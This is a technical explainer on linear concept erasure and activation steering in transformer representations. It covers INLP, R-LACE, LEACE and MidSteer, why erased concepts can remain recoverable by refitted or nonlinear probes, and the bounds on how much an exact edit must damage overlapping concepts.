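# Limits of linear concept erasure and steering in transformer representations

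## Removing or steering a concept with a direction

Linear concept erasure and activation steering edit a neural network's internal vectors while it runs, without retraining it. Erasure removes a property from these vectors, such as the gender of the person a text describes. Steering strengthens or weakens a property, such as positive sentiment, by adding another vector to them. Researchers use erasure to make classifiers fairer and to test which information a model relies on, and they use steering to change a language model's behaviour. Both techniques are based on the assumption that the network encodes the property along one direction in its vector space.

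After erasure, a new classifier may still detect the property in the edited vectors. Steering may change properties other than the intended one. A better direction can fix some of these failures, but others remain for every direction because of how the network arranges its information or how the properties occur together in the data.

### The residual stream and the linear representation hypothesis

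A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, its embedding. Each layer in a stack then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Apart from a normalisation step, each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and writes to it through another. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer removes it. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. Rotating the whole space, along with the matrices that read from and write to it, would leave the model's behaviour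 unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no special status and anyone looking for a concept in the stream has to look for directions.

Here, a concept is a labelled property of the input or output, such as grammatical number or sentiment. The vector h is the residual stream at one token and one layer. A concept direction is a vector v along which the concept's value can be read or changed. The dot product h·v gives the reading. A probe is a classifier trained on values of h to predict a concept. A linear probe computes w·h + b, where w is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant, and predicts "positive" when the result is above zero.

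The reason to expect that a direction can remove or steer a concept is the linear representation hypothesis, the hypothesis that networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which transformer language models lay out on a circle. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because finding a feature that is not a direction doesn't rule out that others are. Lee and colleagues want each claim to be about one model, one layer, one feature and one dataset, and to specify whether a linear probe can read the feature or whether the model's later computation uses it, since a successful probe shows only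 that the feature is readable. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) also treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses.

A space of d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, but a network may have many more features to store. Superposition is the storage of more features than there are dimensions, which forces some of their directions to overlap. The overlap of two directions, written ρ, is the cosine of the angle between them. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a reading along one direction picks up some of every overlapping feature that is active on the same input. Networks can tolerate this when few features are active at once. For example, two features can share a single dimension, with one stored as positive numbers and the other as negative. A simple nonlinear step that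 sets negative numbers to zero recovers each feature almost perfectly if both are rare, while every linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

### Deleting, adding and finding a direction

For a direction v of length 1, the basic erasing operation is directional ablation:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The dot product measures how far h extends along v, and the subtraction removes exactly that much. Since v·v = 1, the new reading h′·v is zero for every input. With h = (3, 4) and v = (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). Steering adds a multiple of the direction instead:

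h′ = h + αv

The added vector is the steering vector. The number α sets its strength, and a negative α reverses its direction. With α = 2, the same h becomes (5, 4). Ablation gives all inputs the same reading along v, whereas steering shifts all the readings by the same amount and so preserves the differences between them. In either case, the model continues its forward pass from the edited vector.

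Finding v requires labelled examples. One method subtracts the average activation for the negative examples from the average for the positive examples, v ∝ μ⁺ − μ⁻. The other trains a linear probe, usually by logistic regression, and uses its weight vector w as the direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both methods. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out that the probe can separate the classes better than the difference of means, because training fits it to all the examples and not just to two averages.

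*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that the difference of means and the probe weights gave almost the same sentiment direction in the first layer of GPT-2 small, with a cosine of 0.99. Ablating the sentiment direction removed 76% of a model's above-chance accuracy at classifying film reviews. Adding larger and larger negative multiples of it turned the continuation of an enthusiastic review negative. Yet a direction that works well for detecting a concept is not always good for changing it. In a larger model, Pythia-1.4b, the researchers swapped the activations' components along each direction between positive and negative reviews. This flipped the output in 17.4% of cases with the difference of means and 16.8% with the probe weights, compared with 53.5% for a direction learned from its effect on the output.

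Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, give a reason why the difference of class means and a logistic-regression probe can yield different directions for the same concept. This can happen when truth lies along one direction and an unrelated feature lies along another that is not perpendicular to it. For example, let h = t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8), where truth t and the other feature f are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often. The difference of class means is (2, 0), which points exactly along truth. Logistic regression instead finds the direction (0.8, −0.6), which classifies perfectly and is perpendicular to the other feature, so that feature does not affect the probe's output.

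The direction (0.8, −0.6) is the wrong one to delete. Ablating it leaves the coordinate 0.6t + f, which still depends on truth (t), and a probe retrained from scratch on the edited activations gets 75% right. Ablating (1, 0) leaves only 0.8f, so a retrained probe is at chance, while the other feature (f) remains perfectly readable.

### INLP and R-LACE

Much of the early work on erasure tried to remove the information about a concept that remained after the first direction was deleted. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear probe for the concept, removes the probe's weight direction from all the vectors, then trains a new probe on the result and repeats until no probe beats guessing the majority class. Each round removes one more dimension from the data.

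The researchers tested INLP on GloVe word vectors, an older technology that assigns each word one fixed vector. A linear classifier at first separated male-biased from female-biased words perfectly, but its accuracy fell to 49.3% after 35 rounds of INLP. A small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time. This did not surprise the researchers, because INLP targets only linear classifiers. They concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of perpendicular directions.

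Two years later that conclusion looked doubtful. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, set erasure up as a game between a predictor and an eraser:

min over θ, max over P, of Σ ℓ(yₙ, θ·Pxₙ)

Here xₙ is an activation, yₙ its label and ℓ the prediction loss (for logistic regression, a fixed function first turns θ·Pxₙ into a probability). The predictor chooses weights θ to minimize the loss, while the eraser chooses P, a projection that removes k directions, to maximize it. Such projections do not form a convex set, which makes the game hard to solve, so the method, R-LACE, also allows P to be a weighted average of projections. It alternates gradient steps on θ and P, returning P to the permitted set after each of its updates. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes INLP as a sequential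 counterpart of this game.

On short biographies encoded by BERT, an early transformer, a linear probe predicted gender with 99.3% accuracy. Deleting one direction with INLP lowered that to 99.0%, while deleting one with R-LACE lowered it to 52.5%, about the level of guessing the majority class. INLP had to delete roughly 100 directions to get the same effect, which also reduced accuracy at predicting the person's profession from 79.1% to 71.9%. R-LACE reduced it only to 78.9%.

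INLP deletes the direction that predicts best, which is generally not the one whose removal hurts prediction most. In the truth example, it would therefore need a second round, which would delete the only remaining coordinate and the unrelated feature with it. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) reached a similar result with a simpler method, in which a single projection along the difference of class means hid gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. *LEACE* (2023) later replaced the search with a closed formula that provably prevents every linear probe from recovering the concept. None of these methods protects against nonlinear classifiers, which still recovered gender from the GloVe vectors with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

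### Four causes of failure

In the INLP episode, the edit failed because of estimation error. The method found a poor direction, and a better method fixed the problem. The truth example illustrates this kind of error in two dimensions. Poor data can also cause estimation error. Marks and Tegmark report that in simple statements like "The city of X is in Y", truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability a large language model gives the text, so a direction fitted to those statements alone may mix truth with plausibility. In the negated versions the correlation is −0.63, and adding them to the training data helps separate the two. It is also estimation error when a direction detects a concept well but barely changes the output, provided some other direction would change it.

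A geometric limit is a failure that remains for every choice of direction, because of how the concepts lie in the representation. For example, suppose three concept directions lie in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and an edit is meant to raise the reading of the first (the target concept) without changing the readings of the other two (the control concepts). Adding αv, where v is the unit vector along the first direction, lowers each control reading by α/2. Turning v until it is perpendicular to the second direction leaves the second reading unchanged, but the third then drops by 0.87α, as much as the first rises. Only the zero vector in the plane is perpendicular to both control directions, so no steering vector in the plane can raise the target and leave both controls unchanged. How much damage an exact edit must do depends on how much the concept directions overlap. The circle of weekdays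 imposes a different limit. The step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday, so no single steering vector advances every day by one. A rotation can, so a geometric limit on directions need not apply to other kinds of edit.

When two concepts are statistically dependent in the data, no edit, linear or not, can remove all information about one and keep all information about the other. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of nurse and surgeon biographies, where 90% of the nurses are women and 90% of the surgeons are men. Even if gender and profession are encoded in perpendicular directions, deleting the gender direction completely leaves profession, which predicts gender with 90% accuracy. An edit must therefore either remove some information about profession or aim for less than full erasure of gender. The 2020 INLP paper took the second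 option by training each probe on people from a single, randomly chosen profession. This pushes towards hiding gender within each profession but leaves whatever the profession itself reveals about gender.

A concept is redundant when the model holds further copies of it in directions, layers or components that the edit did not touch. Suppose we plot reviews by their sentiment reading at an adjective on the horizontal axis and at a later comma in the sentence on the vertical axis. Positive reviews sit at the top right and negative ones at the bottom left. An edit at the adjective can remove the horizontal difference, but the vertical difference still separates the reviews. Tigges and colleagues found that models do gather sentiment at commas and other neutral tokens, and that ablating the sentiment direction at the commas alone reduced above-chance accuracy by 36%. A better direction solves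 the problem only when the copies lie in the same activation vector, where a direction that combines them can capture both. Otherwise the researcher has to edit in more places, or earlier, before the model makes the copy.

Several causes can operate at once and produce similar symptoms: the refitted probe still works, or a control concept moves. A researcher who mistakes a geometric limit for estimation error will keep collecting examples and refining probes, but each new direction will only damage a different control concept. The opposite mistake is to give up too early. Lee and colleagues describe a small transformer trained on Othello game records, where linear probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75% accuracy. This could have been mistaken for evidence that the network stored the board nonlinearly. The same kind of probe reached 99% when researchers instead tested whether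 a stone belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent.

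## What linear erasure guarantees and what it leaves behind

LEACE, the closed-form method that followed INLP and R-LACE, guarantees linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor can use the activations to achieve a lower loss on the concept than the best constant guess. This holds for every convex loss, including squared error and the cross-entropy used in logistic regression. A loss is convex if the loss of an average prediction is never higher than the average loss of the individual predictions.

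### The equal-means theorem

*LEACE* proves that activations linearly guard a concept exactly when all classes have the same mean activation. For a concept with two values, the positive and negative examples must have the same average activation, but their distributions can differ in spread and shape.

Equal class means are enough because they prevent any linear predictor from achieving a lower loss than the best constant guess. Suppose a predictor outputs b + w·x, where x is an activation vector. Replacing each prediction with the average for its class cannot increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Since the predictor is linear, its average prediction for a class equals its prediction at the class mean. All classes share that mean, so the averaged predictor is a constant guess whose loss is no higher than the original predictor's.

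For the other direction, suppose a constant probability p minimizes the cross-entropy among all linear predictors, and let the label z be 0 or 1. At a minimum, small changes to b or w cannot lower the loss, so both derivatives are zero:

E[p − z] = 0 and E[(p − z)x] = 0

The first equation implies that p is the share of positive examples. The second then implies p·E[x] = E[zx] = p·E[x | z = 1], so the positive class has the same mean as the whole dataset, and so does the negative class. If the means differed, a small change to w in the right direction would lower the loss below that of the constant guess.

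Equal class means are also equivalent to zero covariance between the activations and the labels, because the covariance of a coordinate xᵢ with z is p(E[xᵢ | z = 1] − E[xᵢ]). Let Σxz be the vector of these covariances, or a matrix with one column per class when there are more than two classes. An affine edit Ax + c changes Σxz into AΣxz, so it guards the concept exactly when AΣxz = 0. With two classes, Σxz points along the difference of class means, so the edit must remove that difference but can change anything else. This explains why a single projection along the difference of means could match 35 rounds of INLP.

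### The smallest edit that works

Many edits satisfy AΣxz = 0, including one that sets every activation to zero. LEACE is the one that changes the activations least:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation over the whole dataset. The matrix W is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σxx. It whitens the activations, which means it transforms them so that their coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. The symbol ⁺ stands for the pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but exists even when some directions have no variance, so W⁺ undoes the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the space spanned by the columns of WΣxz, which are the directions in which the whitened activations vary with the concept. The formula centres and whitens the activation, keeps only the part along these directions, converts it back to the original coordinates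 and subtracts it from the original activation.

With two classes, the formula becomes easier to read. Let δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻ be the difference of class means. Then

r(x) = x − (g·(x − μ))δ, with g = Σxx⁻¹δ / (δ·Σxx⁻¹δ)

The vector g points in the same direction as the weights of a linear probe fitted by least squares. So LEACE measures the concept along the probe's direction and removes it along the difference of means.

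In the earlier truth example, x = t(1, 0) + f(0.6, 0.8) for truth t and another feature f, and g is (0.5, −0.375), parallel to the logistic-regression weights. The reading g·x is 0.5t and δ is (2, 0), so LEACE subtracts their product, t(1, 0), and leaves the other feature's full contribution, f(0.6, 0.8). Plain ablation of (1, 0) leaves only (0, 0.8f), because it also deletes the part of the other feature that lies along the truth direction. The mean squared change is 1.36 for ablation and 1 for LEACE. LEACE is an oblique projection, which means it removes one direction while leaving another, non-perpendicular direction unchanged.

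LEACE minimizes the mean squared distance E‖r(x) − x‖² among all affine edits that guard the concept. The same edit is optimal for every norm that comes from an inner product, because the problem can be solved separately for each coordinate. Each solution is the linear function of x closest to the original coordinate among those uncorrelated with the concept, so weighting the coordinates differently does not change it.

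LEACE minimizes the average change over the data, so a single activation may still change a lot. Oblique projections can also lengthen vectors. When the LEACE researchers first applied the edit at every layer of a model, a procedure they call concept scrubbing, activations at certain layers of some models grew until the model produced no valid output. They fixed this by mixing LEACE with an orthogonal projection. Both matrices satisfy AΣxz = 0, so any mixture of them does too. LEACE's average change is the smallest possible only among edits that do not use each input's label. With labels, subtracting the difference between the class mean and the overall mean from each activation can achieve zero covariance with a smaller change.

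### Where estimation still matters

The best affine edit for linear guardedness can be computed from the true means and covariances, and searching for a better direction cannot improve on it. In practice, researchers estimate these quantities from a sample and often apply the edit to other data.

Sampling error can leave much of a concept linearly decodable after erasure. Suppose the activations have 1,024 independent, normally distributed coordinates with mean 0 and variance 1, and the concept is the sign of the first coordinate. Before erasure, a linear probe can classify the concept perfectly. If we estimate the difference between the two class means from 1,000 examples and delete that direction, the best possible refitted linear probe still gets about 79% right. With 10,000 examples, this falls to about 62%. The concept is only partly removed because noise in the other 1,023 coordinates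 tilts the estimated direction away from the true one.

Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, point out that a new logistic probe learns nothing if it is trained on the same examples used to equalize the class means. Its chance-level accuracy follows from the algebra and is not evidence about new data. They therefore fit the edit on one part of the data, train a new probe on a second, and measure its accuracy on a third.

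Distribution shift can break the guarantee even when the edit is fitted on unlimited data. An edit fitted to a mixture of professions equalizes the mean activations of men and women over the whole mixture. The means may still differ among nurses and be offset by an opposite difference among surgeons. In that case, the means would no longer be equal in a dataset with a different proportion of nurses.

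### Steering and switching as affine edits

A common, simpler edit in steering research is to ablate the normalized difference of means, v. Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) prove in *MidSteer* that this is identical to LEACE when the activations have mean zero and an identity covariance matrix, meaning that every coordinate has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. Whitening then changes nothing, so the LEACE formula reduces to x − (x·v)v.

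Real activations rarely meet these conditions. Ablation still linearly erases the concept, because it removes the difference of means regardless of the covariance, but it is generally no longer the smallest edit that does so. The result also doesn't extend to adding a steering vector, which leaves the difference of means unchanged and so doesn't erase the concept.

Gaintseva and colleagues also consider switching a concept instead of erasing it. Steering researchers sometimes subtract the component along v twice, x − 2(x·v)v, which reflects the activation to the opposite side. For whitened, centred activations, this is the smallest affine edit that reverses the sign of the covariance with the concept. LEACE-Switch extends this to the general case by replacing P with 2P in the LEACE formula. Both versions swap the classes, so an edit that turns horses into motorcycles also turns motorcycles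 into horses.

To get a one-way switch, MidSteer changes the constraint. After the edit, the activations must have the covariance with the source concept that they originally had with the target concept. For one source and one target, with covariance vectors Σ₁ and Σ₂, the smallest affine edit is

r(x) = x + (g₁·(x − μ))(Σ₂ − Σ₁), with g₁ = Σxx⁻¹Σ₁ / (Σ₁·Σxx⁻¹Σ₁)

It measures the source concept, subtracts that amount of Σ₁, and adds the same amount of Σ₂. If Σ₂ is zero, the result is LEACE.

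In the image generator SDXL, reflection, LEACE-Switch and MidSteer all raised the image's similarity to "motorcycle" from 49 to about 69 when the prompt asked for a horse. When the prompt already asked for a motorcycle, reflection and LEACE-Switch lowered that similarity from 71 to 53, while MidSteer left it at 71. MidSteer did better because it is designed to make a one-way switch, not because it estimates the motorcycle direction more accurately.

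MidSteer also outperformed the reflection-style edit when switching toxicity to helpfulness in Llama-2-7b-chat. At the highest strength, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281 and left helpfulness unchanged. The reflection-style edit raised toxicity slightly, to 0.380, and reduced a score for how well unrelated concepts were preserved from 8.46 to 3.11 out of 10. But "minimal disturbance" means only that MidSteer changes the activations as little as the constraint allows. The theorem does not cover what later, nonlinear layers do with the edited activations. When the researchers switched violence to peace in SDXL, MidSteer suppressed violence most but also moved the images furthest from the originals.

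### Equal means with different spreads

Activations with equal class means can still reveal the concept. Suppose the activation is a single number x and the two classes are equally common. In both classes x is normally distributed with mean 0, but its variance is 1 in class 0 and 9 in class 1. Because the means are equal, x linearly guards the class and LEACE leaves x unchanged.

Large values in either direction are still more likely to come from class 1. The two densities cross where |x| is about 1.57. A rule that predicts class 1 when |x| is above that value and class 0 otherwise is right for 88% of class 0 and 60% of class 1, or 74% overall. This rule is nonlinear, so a guarantee about linear predictors doesn't cover it.

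More surprisingly, a linear rule also beats chance. Answering "class 1" whenever x > 1.5 is right for 93% of class 0 and 31% of class 1, which averages to 62%. The theorem still holds because it concerns convex losses, and accuracy is not a convex loss. Mean squared error is convex. If the classes are coded as −1 and +1 and the rule is given a score, s = w(x − 1.5), that is positive when x > 1.5, its mean squared error is 1 + 7.25w². Any nonzero weight w therefore does worse than always guessing zero, which has an error of 1.

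This happens because class 1 also has many points far to the left. The score for x = −6 is −7.5w, a confident wrong answer that produces a large squared error. Accuracy counts it as one mistake, the same as a point that is only just misclassified. A probe trained by logistic regression therefore learns a weight of zero, which seems to confirm that the concept is gone, even though someone who chose the threshold directly could still exploit the activations.

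The same gap affects fairness. Linear guardedness gives both classes the same average score under every linear predictor, a condition that *LEACE* calls statistical parity. But decisions usually depend on whether a score passes a threshold, and the two classes can still pass it at different rates. In this example, the rule x > 1.5 selects 31% of class 1 and 7% of class 0.

### What a later classifier can recover

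People often erase a concept so they can train a classifier that does not depend on it. They might erase gender from biographies, then train a classifier to predict profession. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) studied whether that classifier's predictions can still reveal the erased concept. They consider log-linear models, such as logistic regression, which convert linear scores into probabilities. They call activations guarded when the best log-linear model for predicting the concept from them improves on the class frequencies by less than a small amount ε.

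If the concept and the new label are both binary, the predicted labels also provably reveal less than ε about the concept. The proof covers only predictors that output one of two probabilities, δ or 1 − δ, depending on which side of a boundary the activation falls. Chaining two of these predictors produces another of the same kind, so any that could recover the concept from the predicted labels could be chained with the label predictor to recover it directly from the activations. This would contradict the assumption that the activations were guarded.

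The restriction matters in the example with unequal variances. There, x satisfies LEACE's condition, but a classifier that answers yes when x > 1.5 still predicts the concept with 62% accuracy. The binary theorem does not apply to this example because a predictor that can output only 62% and 38% beats the constant guess, which violates the theorem's condition. Satisfying LEACE's condition is therefore not enough to apply the theorem.

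When a classifier has more than two labels, the protection can fail completely. In one example, four clusters of activations lie at (1, 1), (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the concept is positive in the first two and negative in the others. Both classes then have mean (0, 0). A four-label classifier whose weight vectors point at the four clusters gives each cluster its own label, so the label determines the concept. The classifier's four scores are linear in the activation, so they give a linear predictor no information about the concept. The leak comes from choosing the highest score, which is nonlinear.

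Ravfogel and colleagues extend this construction to any arrangement in which flat boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain a single concept value. The counterexample also applies to a language model's output layer followed by a softmax, because together they form a multiclass model that assigns a probability to every token in the vocabulary. Earlier work had suggested that the output layer could not recover a linearly erased concept because the layer is linear. The proof shows that a classifier that recovers the erased concept can exist, but not that ordinary training would produce one.

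There is some evidence that refitting a classifier after erasure can restore much of the gender gap that erasure removed. The LEACE paper erased gender from BERT's encodings of biographies and compared how often a classifier correctly recognized the professions of men and of women. The typical gap within a profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When the profession classifier was refitted on the edited encodings, the gap rose to 0.158, while accuracy improved only from 77.3% to 78.1%. Multiclass leakage may have contributed, but the gap could also have returned because LEACE equalizes the mean encodings of men and women across all professions together, not within each profession, where the gap is measured.

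### Erasure against nonlinear probes

The equal-means theorem can also help guard against nonlinear probes, because many of them are linear in a longer list of features. For instance, a quadratic probe on a single number x is a linear probe on the pair (x, x²). In the example with unequal variances, the mean of x² is 1 in one class and 9 in the other, so a quadratic probe can detect the difference. Blocking every quadratic probe requires the classes to have equal means for both x and x².

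A kernel is a function that calculates the dot product of two such feature lists without writing them out, so the lists can be very long or even infinite. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) used kernels to play the R-LACE game in the larger feature space. The eraser deletes one direction there, and the predictor tries to recover the concept from the rest. Solving the game directly takes time proportional to the fourth power of the number of examples, so the researchers approximated each feature list with a shorter one.

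The edited feature list then has to be turned back into an activation, which is often impossible to do exactly. For example, replacing x² with the constant 5 turns the pair (x, x²) into (x, 5), but no number has these features unless its square is 5. The researchers therefore train a small neural network to produce an activation whose features are as close as possible to the edited ones.

In tests on GloVe and BERT vectors, a kernel probe could still classify gender with over 99% accuracy after linear erasure. Kernelized erasure protected against probes that used the same kernel as the eraser, but probes with other kernels could recover gender.

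For example, suppose x is −1 or 1 with equal probability in class 0, while in class 1 it is 0 with probability 3/4 and −2 or 2 with probability 1/8 each. In both classes x has mean 0 and x² has mean 1, so no quadratic probe can achieve a lower convex loss than a constant guess. Yet (x² − 1)² is always 0 in class 0 and at least 1 in class 1, so a fourth-degree probe separates the classes perfectly. An edit designed for one kernel equalizes the averages that kernel compares, but may leave unequal the averages compared by another kernel.

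With some kernels, including the widely used Gaussian kernel, the feature lists are rich enough that any two different distributions have different means. If the means in such a space were exactly equal, no probe could tell the distributions apart. The practical method doesn't achieve this, because it shortens the feature lists, deletes one direction and only approximates the mapping back to an activation.

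*LEACE* conjectures that no tractable edit can defeat all nonlinear probes without damaging the activations, unless we know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could contain the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption. This argument does not prove that the limit applies to trained transformers, and newer nonlinear erasers aim to protect against broader families of probes.

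### Why the number of erased directions is not a dimension

Jin and colleagues prove that the number of directions INLP deletes can change when we rewrite the same information in different coordinates. This number is therefore not a reliable measure of a concept's dimension, though the INLP researchers used it in much that way for gender.

Let S and N be independent numbers drawn from N(0, 1), and let the concept be the sign of S. For a fixed number a, define the activation as

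xₐ = (S + aN, N)

Changing a shears the space, sliding each point along the first axis in proportion to its second coordinate. This loses no information, because subtracting a times the second coordinate from the first recovers S. For every value of a, one linear readout determines the concept, and a single rank-one edit that sets the first coordinate to zero removes it completely.

When a = 0, iterative erasure needs one round. The least-squares probe finds the direction (1, 0), and deleting it leaves only N. For any other a, the probe weights are proportional to (1, −a), because this combination cancels N and recovers S exactly. Deleting that direction leaves the perpendicular one, (a, 1), and the reading along it, aS + (1 + a²)N, still depends on S. When a = 1, the reading is S + 2N, whose sign matches the concept about 65% of the time. A second round finds and deletes this direction,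 which removes the last of the two dimensions. Erasure now takes two rounds instead of one, although the concept and the information in the activation are the same. Adding a ridge penalty, which discourages large probe weights, doesn't remove this difference.

The effect can be much larger. Jin and colleagues constructed an eight-dimensional example in which two directions determine the concept. The count was two in perpendicular coordinates. When they applied 50 random invertible maps at each of four levels of distortion, the count was always eight, the dimension of the whole space. Even the mildest level, which stretched the most stretched direction only three times as much as the least stretched, gave this result.

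With finite data, small shears may go unnoticed. In a version where the concept was an angle and each round could remove two directions, the researchers trained probes on 4,000 examples and stopped when accuracy on held-out data fell too low. All 20 runs stopped after one round at a = 0 and a = 0.25. At every tested value from 0.5 upwards, all 20 runs needed at least two rounds, and at a = 1 the average was 5.75 rounds.

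The count becomes stable if the definition of "perpendicular" changes along with the coordinates. For example, measuring angles using the covariance of the data gave a count of two every time in the eight-dimensional test. But other geometries also produce stable counts, and Jin and colleagues see no reason to treat the one based on covariance as correct for meaning.

A transformer favours some coordinates over others. Unlike a rotation, a shear of the residual stream generally changes the model's behaviour, because the normalisation step depends on the length of each vector. But even in fixed coordinates, the number of rounds INLP needs depends on other features as well as the concept. The activation xₐ can also be written as S(1, 0) + N(a, 1), the sum of a concept and an unrelated feature whose directions overlap when a is not zero. The truth example, where INLP also needs two rounds, has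 the same form. A high count can therefore mean that other features overlap with the concept, not that the concept has many dimensions.

The number of directions that LEACE removes does not measure a concept's dimension either. For a concept with two values, LEACE removes at most one direction, however complicated the concept's layout. In the example with four clusters it removes none, because the class means already coincide, even though reading the concept requires both coordinates.

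## How much an exact edit must damage other concepts

LEACE hides a concept from linear probes with the smallest average change to the activations, but its formula has no constraint that preserves a particular control concept. Adding one makes the average change larger. The size of the increase depends on how much the concepts' directions overlap and how often the concepts occur together in the data.

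### The overlap bound

Let u and v be the directions, each of length 1, along which a model writes a control concept and the target concept. Their overlap is ρ = u·v. We want a linear map P that keeps the control, Pu = u, and deletes the target, Pv = 0. Because P is linear,

P(u − ρv) = Pu − ρPv = u

The vector u − ρv has squared length 1 − 2ρ² + ρ² = 1 − ρ², while its image u has length 1. So P stretches this vector by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ²). The norm of P is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, which gives

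‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − ρ²)

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, prove this bound and give a map that reaches it, though their map deletes everything except u. A gentler map also reaches it:

h′ = h − (w·h)v, with w = (v − ρu)/(1 − ρ²)

This is an oblique projection. It measures the target along w, which is perpendicular to u, and subtracts the result along v. Any vector perpendicular to both u and v is unchanged.

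The alternative is orthogonal removal, or plain ablation of v. It never lengthens a vector, but it shortens the control direction u to u − ρv.

| Overlap ρ | Least amplification if the control stays exact | Share of u's squared length left by orthogonal removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.15 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 2.29 | 0.19 |
| 0.99 | 7.09 | 0.02 |

At an overlap of 0.5, orthogonal removal and the exact edit both do little damage. At 0.99, orthogonal removal destroys nearly all of the control concept's contribution, while the exact edit turns a disturbance of size 1 along u − ρv into one of size 7.09 along u, where it looks like the control concept.

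The bound concerns the worst direction, and the average over the data can behave differently. *LEACE* gives an example with activations (s, s + z), where s and the concept z are independent and each is +1 or −1. The directions for s and z are (1, 1) and (0, 1), with an overlap of 0.71. Ablating the second coordinate changes the activations by a mean squared distance of 2. The oblique projection to (s, s) changes them by only 1, even though it stretches (1, 0) to (1, 1), by the full factor of 1.41 that the bound requires, because it also shrinks (1, 2) to (1, 1). Samanta and colleagues also stress that the bound describes contributions to the activation, so it does not directly predict errors in the model's output.

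Allowing a little damage helps less than one might expect. Suppose the edit may move u by a distance δ, may leave a remnant of v of length ε, and may stretch no vector by more than K. To find the trade-off, write u = ρv + √(1 − ρ²)s, where s has length 1 and is perpendicular to v. The edited u has length at least 1 − δ, but its two parts together contribute at most |ρ|ε + K√(1 − ρ²). Therefore

δ + |ρ|ε ≥ 1 − K√(1 − ρ²)

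When ρ = 0.99, an edit that deletes the target completely and at most doubles lengths (K = 2) must move the control direction by at least 0.72. If the edit can stretch lengths up to fivefold (K = 5), it must still move the control direction by at least 0.29.

If |ρ| = 1, then u is v or −v. Pv = 0 therefore implies Pu = 0, and no amount of amplification helps.

### Many small overlaps

An edit usually has to protect more than one control concept, and small overlaps add up. If P keeps several control directions, it also keeps every combination of them. The bound then depends on the overlap r between v and the closest combination, and the same argument gives ‖P‖ ≥ 1/√(1 − r²).

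For example, suppose the target has an overlap of 0.3 with each of ten mutually perpendicular controls. Protecting one of them requires an amplification of only 1.05. Protecting all ten gives r² = 10 × 0.09 = 0.9 and an amplification of 3.16. Adding an eleventh control with the same overlap raises the amplification to 10. If the target direction is itself a combination of control directions, r is 1 and no linear map can delete it while keeping them all. This happens in the earlier example of three directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, where each direction is minus the sum of the other two.

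Mutually perpendicular concept directions would avoid this damage, but superposition rules them out because it packs more than d concepts into d dimensions, which hold at most d perpendicular directions. Once the control directions span the whole space, the only linear map that leaves them all unchanged is the identity.

An exact linear edit can be impossible even when every pair of concept directions has only a small overlap. If a million vectors in d ≈ 6,500 dimensions have random coordinates of +1/√d or −1/√d, a standard calculation shows that all their pairwise overlaps will be below 0.1 with 99% probability. But the vectors other than the target almost certainly span the space, which rules out an exact linear edit.

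### How many features a model can store and read

An approximate edit needs the other features to stay readable, within some tolerance. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, study how many dimensions this requires. They assume that an activation is a sum

h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ

where zᵢ is the value of feature i, between −1 and 1, and aᵢ is its representation vector. At most k of the m features are active at once. Each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ, and the reading bᵢ·h must be within ε of zᵢ on every permitted input.

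For a fixed ε and a linear decoder, on the order of k² log m dimensions are provably enough to represent m features with k active at a time, and on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k) are provably necessary when m is large enough relative to k. The number of features can therefore grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number of active features roughly quadruples the dimensions needed. If the decoder may be nonlinear, compressed sensing, the older theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, shows that on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions are enough.

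The upper bound comes from the random vectors above. If every overlap is below ε/k, the other active features together disturb a reading by less than ε. The number of dimensions needed grows with the inverse square of the permitted overlap, which gives the bound its factor of k².

For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the matrix of all products bᵢ·aⱼ. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank cannot exceed d. A large matrix with these properties must have some off-diagonal entries that are not tiny. They apply this fact to every sufficiently large subset of features, then use a theorem about graphs to find one probe that many features disturb. Enough of those disturbances have the same sign to add up to an error of more than ε.

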